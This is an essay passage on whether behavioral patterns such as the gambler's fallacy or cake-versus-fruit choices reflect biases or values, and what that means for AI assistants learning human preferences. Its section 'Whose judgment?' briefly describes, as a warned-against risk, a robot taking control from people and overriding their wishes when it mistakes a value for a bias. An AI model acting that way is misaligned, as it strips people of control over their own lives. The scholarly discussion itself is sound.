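Köszegi and Rabin show how much even a modest normative assumption can add to what we infer from behavior. In their example, a woman has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row and bets on the next flip. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance. She bets on tails. Assuming that she wants money and doesn't care how coins land, she must think that tails has at least a 55% chance. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due".

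The assumption also helps us infer her tastes. After the six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Given her false belief that tails is more likely, her request shows that she prefers blueberries. An economist could instead suppose that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads. But if her tastes can depend on coin flips in this way, we can't tell from her request which berries she prefers.

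Standard economics also needs such assumptions. Köszegi and Rabin point out that even if someone always chooses cake over a painful death, her choices can't rule out that she would be happiest if others imposed the death on her. To rule this out, economists have to assume that having a choice doesn't reverse her ranking of the options.

Researchers can partly test an assumption by checking the predictions it helps generate. If the woman believes the gambler's fallacy, she should bet on heads after six tails. She should also misjudge the odds when asked about them, and a lesson in probability might change her bets. If she simply likes betting on change, the lesson probably wouldn't affect her bets. Wrong answers about the odds and different bets after the lesson could make the false belief a much better explanation, though a sufficiently elaborate set of tastes would still fit all the results.

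The general premises of the four tests are harder to check. For example, no experiment can show that people don't value what they would disown on reflection. One can only compare such a premise with judgments about particular cases, such as the three chocolate purchases, and revise whichever seems less certain.

### Whose judgment?

If people's judgments are the standard, variation in those judgments matters. The study of American and Indian explanations of behavior that Armstrong and Mindermann cite attributed the differences to cultural ideas of what a person is rather than to differences in information or experience, so giving everyone the same facts might not produce agreement. However, the study concerned how people explain behavior, which isn't quite the same as whether they consider it irrational.

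Two AI assistants with different standards could reach different conclusions about the same shopper, and watching her for longer wouldn't settle the disagreement. An assistant that learned from people who see courtesy as part of a purchase would keep her away from the rude vendor, while one that learned from people who think only the goods matter would treat her reluctance as a bias and send her there to save money.

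Differences within a culture create the same problem. The assistants could defer to the shopper's own view, but that view may depend on how they ask. Choosing whose judgment to use, and under what conditions, is therefore another normative assumption.

A wrong label could also cause people to lose control over their lives. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from them when they were irrational. Such a robot would override what a person wanted if it mistook one of their values for a bias.

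### A fact to discover or a choice to make

Köszegi and Rabin believe there is often a fact to discover about whether a pattern is a bias or a value. They treat beliefs and utilities as real mental states, and argue that people's behavior reveals their goals even when mistakes keep them from achieving those goals. In their view, the woman who bets on tails has coherent tastes and one false belief, and an observer can identify both.

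Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of mistakes assume that each person contains a rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control.

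SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following this inclination. If they are right, removing all of Joe's errors might not uncover any hidden preference.

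The objection doesn't apply to every case. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell the same product at different prices, it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. Purified preferences would then be a standard for people to meet rather than something already in their heads.

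In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants that people should be consistent but argues that this may not determine which preferences they should have. Thoma's examples include a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In an early version, many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination because the options in each pair differ in only 11% of cases, and they differ in the same way in both pairs.

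People could become consistent by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which change would better reflect their attitude to risk. Until they decide, what is best for them is partly indeterminate.

It may not be possible to separate valuing cleanly from thinking. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her former life, and that these values persist in how she divides up her options. An observer could instead treat the question as a leftover habit and assign it to the planner rather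 than to her values.

The case that there is a discoverable fact about whether a pattern is a bias or a value is strongest when every reasonable assumption gives the same answer. For example, all four tests count against letting a social security number affect how much someone will pay for chocolates. With impatience and loss aversion, the answer often depends on which of a person's conflicting choices the observer trusts, so calling them biases or values is partly a decision. An assistant could leave that decision to the person. But if it asks Joe whether he prefers cake or fruit, he may form a preference only to answer the question, and that preference may depend on which food the assistant mentions first.
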